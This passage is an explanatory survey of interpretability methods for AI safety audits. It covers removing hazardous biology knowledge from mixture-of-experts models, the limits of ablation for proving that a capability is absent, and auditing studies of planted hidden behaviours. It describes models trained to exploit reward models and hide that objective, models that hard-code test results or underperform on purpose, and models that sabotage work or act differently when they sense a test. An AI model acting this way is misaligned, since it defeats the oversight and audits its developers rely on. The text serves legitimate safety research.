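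The OpenAI researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. These maps might let researchers study the sparse model in place of the original. But deleting a circuit from the sparse model doesn't delete it from the original, and finding smaller circuits for simple tasks is still much less than isolating a body of knowledge about viruses so that it can be removed.

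### Whether experts specialise on their own

Mixture-of-experts models already have separable parts, the experts that the router sends tokens to. If one expert handled virology, a developer could delete it.

*RouterInterp* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that experts divide up the subjects so neatly. Text contains far more narrow topics, grammatical patterns and kinds of reasoning than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many of them. These could be related, as with an expert for medical text, but they could equally well be unrelated. In that case the expert would still be specialised, but deleting it would remove a mix of unrelated abilities.

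The evidence is divided. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) argues that a "standing committee" of experts handles much of the processing whatever the subject, and cites earlier findings that routing matches human categories only weakly. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites one study claiming that mixture-of-experts models store knowledge even more diffusely than ordinary models. But it also cites several studies that found that experts specialise by function or meaning, and one that reliably steered behaviour by switching off individual experts.

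Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as specialised. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) scores an expert at 0 if it receives the same mix of tokens as its layer as a whole, and close to 1 if it receives a single narrow kind of token. It separately measures which words the expert promotes, because an expert could receive mostly medical text and do something to it unrelated to medicine. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looks for specialised neurons, both within and across experts, instead of specialised experts. On either view, a developer cannot assume that an expert that receives virology text also stores the virology knowledge.

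### Moving knowledge into new experts

Jin and colleagues therefore added experts to hold the hazardous knowledge. Their method, REX, works on finished models, whereas gradient masking is applied during the original training. They tried it on three models with roughly 26 to 35 billion parameters, much larger than those in the other experiments.

1. In every layer, find the eight experts that the router favours most on hazardous text compared with general text, and add a copy of each. Weaken the originals.
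2. Continue training. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts, and use a light form of RMU on what is left.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The last three rows add ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions, from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material.

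| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

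Deleting the new experts removes real knowledge. By comparison, deleting the same number of original experts at random from Intern-S2 lowered the score by only half a point. But deleting the new experts removes much less than the term "removable experts" suggests. After correcting for guessing, the models kept 65% to 84% of their original performance on biology and 56% to 90% on cybersecurity. The attention heads and the parts that every token passes through had not changed during the move, and the old experts still held some of the knowledge.

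RMU accounts for much of the remaining drop, and fine-tuning largely reverses its effect. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning brought the score back almost exactly to its level after the deletion alone, even though the fine-tuning data contained no life-science texts from which the models could have relearned what RMU removed. Gemma 4 recovered less.

The better figures in the last row assume that the developer does the fine-tuning. A developer can put the new experts back, fine-tune the whole model and delete those experts just before release, which removes most of what the model relearned about the subject. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so the row above better indicates what that person would get. Even so, REX did better than the unlearning methods that Jin and colleagues tested, none of which ended below 60.8% on biology after the same fine-tuning.

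Jin and colleagues also put the new experts back into the cleaned-up Qwen3.5, which raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, and they conclude that these experts store the knowledge. The answer seems more complicated for Intern-S2, where deleting the new experts lowered the score by 15.1 points before the RMU step but by 32.3 points after it. Before that step, other parts of the model could supply many of the same answers, like the backup in the example with two heads.

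### Knowledge that other subjects need

Even a perfect deletion can't remove what a model can infer from the rest of its knowledge. Roland and colleagues measure a model's skill as the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same predictions. In an experiment with children's stories, a filtered model trained without any stories from the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" reached 65% on such stories, and GRAM with that block switched off reached 61%, so most of the skill came from other stories. In the experiments with real subjects, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, so the general text made up for less of the missing knowledge in larger models.

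Dangerous biology also shares facts with medicine, and removing it more thoroughly does more damage to medical knowledge. In Intern-S2, the score on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects was 85.8% after RMU alone and 68.2% when the new experts were deleted as well. Deleting them lowered the score on all other subjects by only a point. The ten subjects make up 15% of the test but accounted for 57 to 75% of the total loss in the three models. For cybersecurity, the MMLU score hardly changed, but Gemma 4's score on school maths problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, and the paper does not explain why.

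A developer could keep the neighbouring subjects by removing less, but *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that a model may combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose. A boundary between weights doesn't prevent that if every piece is on the permitted side. It also doesn't help if a user supplies the missing facts in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to such prompts as data filtering is, because the model keeps its general ability to read and reason about text.

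## What a component-level safety audit can establish

A developer who has deleted virology from a model will want to assure others that the model no longer has it. This is a claim about absence, and most research on circuits and features supports claims of other kinds. An audit that inspects a model's parts or switches them off can lead to any of three claims:

- **Presence:** the model contains a known mechanism, such as heads that copy the numbers of a sum to the position of the answer.
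- **Control:** a named part drives a behaviour that someone has observed. For example, restoring five heads made a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice misbehave far less often.
- **Absence:** no part of the model supports a dangerous capability.

One good experiment can support a claim that a capability is present or that certain components control it, at least for the prompts it covers. A claim that the capability is absent is harder to support, because it has to hold for every combination of components, every prompt and every way of eliciting the capability.

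### Counting the combinations

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so switching off each one in turn takes 1,024 runs of the test. The number of pairs and of groups of three is

$$\binom{1024}{2} = 523{,}776, \qquad \binom{1024}{3} = 178{,}433{,}024$$

If each run takes one minute, testing every head individually takes 17 hours, every pair takes a year, and every group of three takes 339 years. These totals leave out larger groups, MLP blocks and neurons.

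Auditors have to test removing heads in combination, because the effects of removing individual heads don't always add up. Other heads often make up for a missing one, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small's naming task.

Switching off 20 random heads per run covers many pairs at once, but it's still slow. The chance that a run includes both heads of a given pair is

$$\frac{20 \times 19}{1024 \times 1023} \approx \frac{1}{2757}$$

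so it takes about 8,300 runs to have a 95% chance of hitting that pair at least once. A given group of three takes about 470,000. Even when a run does hit the right heads, the auditors have to separate their effect from the damage done by the others.

Ablation can only lower a score that is above the level of guessing, and more computing power wouldn't change that. If a model shows a dangerous ability only after a password that the auditors don't know, its score is already at that level, and removing parts won't change it. If the score is high and removing parts doesn't lower it, the ability could be spread over many parts, or several parts could each supply it. The model would be no less dangerous in either case.

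To check whether a model lacks an ability, it is more direct to try to elicit the ability from the whole model than to inspect its components. For example, auditors can fine-tune the model on the subject and measure how quickly it improves. This test doesn't require them to know where the ability is.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Researchers have studied whether looking inside a model helps in practice by planting a fault in one and asking others to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known case. The researchers taught a model about flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws that training had never rewarded it for exploiting, so it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. Finally, the researchers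 trained it to hide this objective when questioned.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. VentureBeat reported that three of them had the model's weights and samples of its training data. Those three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke the behaviour. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

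The auditing game is good evidence that auditors with deep access can detect a hidden objective. It's weaker evidence that inspecting components helps, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and four teams are too few to separate their effects. An auditor who finds a suspicious document in the training data may not need the weights. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a public version of the model (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025), so others can test auditing methods on it.

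### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Human auditors can't repeat the same test, because they know the answer after the first round. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead and compared how well it did with different tools. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations.

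They planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They also used two kinds of training against confession. The milder kind gave the model examples of evasive answers, and the harsher kind also penalised it for its earlier confessions. This makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it usually had one extra tool. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

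| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Without a helper model to write varied prompts, these tools did no better than chat alone.

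White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped with one group of models. These models had learned the behaviour from documents and had been trained only mildly against confessing it, and the five tools raised the average success rate on them from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from conversations, and they lowered the rate by three to four points on models with the harsher training.

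An internal tool can help the agent discover individual behaviours. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. Two of the black-box tools worked better still, leading to success in 15 runs.

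Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent can fail to use the right evidence even when a tool produces it. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty also misled the agent, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

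Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent might use internal evidence better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect tool design to matter less as agents improve. The white-box tools also mostly read or changed the residual stream as a whole. None switched off heads or neurons, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well an audit that did would work.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to look for planted backdoors (behaviours that a secret trigger switches on), emergent misalignment and traits that a model had picked up from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Fine-tuning had largely reused functions that the neurons already had, so descriptions of the original neurons remained useful. The method requires a trustworthy earlier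 version of the model, and a fault that arose during the original training would be in both versions.

Sheshadri and colleagues also worry that the behaviours planted in their own models may be easier to find than ones that developed over the whole of training, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations.

### The value of a clean result

These success rates can be used to estimate how reassuring it is when an audit finds nothing. Suppose that auditors think a fault is present with probability $p$, and that their method finds such a fault with probability $d$. If the method never raises a false alarm, the probability that the fault is present after a clean audit is

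$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

On the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. If $p$ starts at 50%, a clean audit at that success rate lowers it only to 44%. The best tool on the easiest models had a success rate of 86.6%, and a clean audit at that rate lowers $p$ to 12%.

The same audit can therefore be fairly reassuring or nearly useless, depending on which AuditBench models the audited model most resembles. Nobody knows which of them are most like a future model that hides its faults. Repeating the audit helps less than it would if the runs were independent, because the same agent with the same tool tends to miss the same things.

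The formula's assumption about false alarms is also untested here. All 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent was told to find it, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to find.

### Internal checks before a release

Anthropic now uses evidence from inside its models when it audits them before release. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a short text, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from that text. If the reconstruction is good, the text must contain much of the information in the activation.

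These texts revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its written answer didn't mention a test. Training rewards only the reconstruction and doesn't directly force the texts to be accurate, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents that had these texts did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without the training data. This partly answers the question that the four-team game left open.

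The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) contains a similar check. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from the behavioural audit, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10 for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected this to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models.

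cheema objects that the card contains little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection matters because a connection that a judge sees in the readings is not yet evidence of control. An intervention would test it more directly: suppress the signs of test awareness in the activations, repeat the scenarios and compare the choices.

Anthropic's overall safety judgements rest on much more than readings of a model's internals. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. The rating rose because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the rating at low.

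Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) words its claims about absence cautiously. It says Anthropic's models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The basis for the second claim includes the training process and experience with earlier models as well as the alignment assessment. The report argues separately that safeguards would probably limit the harm if that claim were wrong. Its listed limitations include the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes.

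### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Internal methods can also find things that aren't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. Some points in the salmon's brain appeared to respond. The researchers had tested so many points that a few were bound to pass by chance, and they had deliberately not corrected for this.

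If an auditor tests 1,024 attention heads and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about 51 heads will pass even in a model where none of them matters. If the auditor tests every pair of those heads, about 26,000 pairs will pass. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests prevents most of these errors but makes small real effects harder to detect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a version of the problem that is harder to fix. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations from networks with random weights using many of the usual methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches. These results can be far above chance, so correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove them.

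In the paper's experiments, a probe could predict from any layer of BERT whether a film review was positive, far more accurately than chance. But probes also did well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and they did not do clearly better on any layer of the trained model. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which vectors go with bad reviews.

For grammatical categories such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. The codes for the words in each name already explained about 45% of the variation before the first layer. Randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model clearly outperformed the random ones. Training had added some information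 about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

The test behind these comparisons is simple. Run the whole analysis on the real network and on $B$ randomised ones, and count how many of the randomised networks score at least as high as the real one. If the count is $n$, then

$$p = \frac{n+1}{B+1}$$

estimates how often random networks would produce such a result. With 20 randomised networks, none of which matches the real one, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 5%. If one of them does, it is 2/21, or nearly 10%. The randomised networks don't need any training, so the test is affordable even for large models.

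A circuit can pass this test by reproducing the network's output and still omit part of the mechanism. The paper's worked example is an OR gate whose two units, A and B, each copy the input, 0 or 1. A circuit with either unit alone reproduces the output perfectly. But forcing A to 1 on an input of 0 changes the output to 1, which would not happen if B were the whole mechanism. The same is true with A and B swapped, so the explanation has to include both units. The researchers knew which intervention to try in this network, but finding the right ones in a large model is an open problem.

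### Controls for an audit

The failures in this and earlier experiments suggest six controls.

| Control | What the auditors do | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random units | Repeat the intervention on equally many random units of the same kind, with equal effort to make it work | Any intervention of this size would have had the effect |
| Random networks | Repeat the analysis on copies with random weights | The method finds patterns that training didn't create |
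| Other tasks | Measure the same intervention on unrelated tests | General damage looks like the loss of one ability |
| Repeated extraction | Run the search several times with different samples of prompts | Most of the list is noise from one search |
| Joint ablation | Switch off the candidates together as well as singly | Backups hide an important part |
| Held-out inputs | Score the final list on prompts that the search didn't use | The units matter only for the original questions |

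*Ghost Hunt*, a recent study of backdoors by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, shows why an audit should test random units for comparison. The researchers tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction that earlier work had used to detect them, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but an auditor looking for a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. The study also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, so an audit's tests of other tasks should include some that require written answers.

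"Random network" can mean several things, and each version tests something different. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters at all. Keeping the codes for words and randomising the later layers, as in the geography experiment, tests whether those layers add anything. A checkpoint from early in training tests whether the pattern appeared before the ability did. This last comparison is the most useful for a dangerous capability, if the developer has saved the checkpoints.

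Checks such as joint ablation and held-out inputs can provide quite solid evidence that a capability is present or that a component controls it. They provide weaker evidence that a capability is absent, because joint ablation reduces the number of untested combinations of components but can't bring it near zero, and held-out inputs include only cases somebody thought of.

### Looking inside and testing the whole model

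People argue for internal inspection because behavioural tests can fail. A model may behave well because it treats the situation as a test, or misbehave only in settings that the tests don't include. In 2026, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its own work, for example by deleting data. They generally did so only when Anthropic staff were using them, so ordinary tests would show little of the sabotage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that standard behavioural safety measures aren't robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model seems to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an auditing game in which auditors with only black-box access failed to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

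The opposing argument is that internal methods have their own weaknesses, which are harder to see. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. A developer with a neat diagram of a model's "deception circuit" may stop looking for other routes to the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that controls are still needed when measuring an explanation's practical usefulness, because a method can look useful on a benchmark but be no better than a random one.

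Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different claims. People who favour internal inspection mostly point to discoveries, such as a hidden objective or unspoken awareness of a test, while their critics mostly object to assurances that nothing is there. An internal method that often fails can still be valuable for discovery, because auditors can check its leads by other means, but every failure weakens the assurances based on it.

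How much a clean internal inspection should add to clean behavioural tests is still disputed. It adds most if the two methods miss different faults, and AuditBench offers only mixed evidence that they do. Sparse autoencoders helped with a behaviour that chat usually missed, but so did better prompting. White-box tools did worst on the models trained more harshly against confessing, for which auditors would most want an independent check. It therefore seems reasonable to use internal inspection to supplement tests of the whole model, including attempts to draw out hidden abilities by fine-tuning, but not to replace them.

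### One audit, worded twice

Suppose that auditors examine an invented model with 1,024 attention heads. They use 400 questions about hazardous chemistry, each with four possible answers, and the intact model gets 58% of them right. They replace each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and the score never falls by more than three points. They write:

> We inspected every attention head in the model and found none that supports hazardous chemistry. The model lacks this capability and is safe to release.

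The model scores above the 25% expected from guessing, so it does have the knowledge. The auditors wrongly concluded that the knowledge was absent because no single head carries it.

They then switch off together the 20 heads whose individual removal did the most damage, and test the model on 400 new questions. The intact model again scores 58%, and the score without these heads is 41%. For comparison, they remove 50 random sets of 20 heads. The average loss is two points and no set costs more than six, so $p$ is 1/51, or about 2%. But removing the 20 chosen heads also costs 12 points on a test of general knowledge. The evidence supports a statement like this:

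The model answered 58% of 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, so it has some knowledge of the subject. Replacing the output of any single attention head with its average lowered the score by at most three points. Replacing the outputs of 20 selected heads together lowered the score on new questions by 17 points, compared with an average of two points for 50 random sets of heads. The selected heads contribute to the model's answers, but they also affect its general knowledge. The auditors ran the selection once and did not test other combinations of heads. They also did not test MLP blocks, neurons, written answers or the model after fine-tuning. The results do not show that removing these heads would make the model safe, or that the model lacks other dangerous capabilities.
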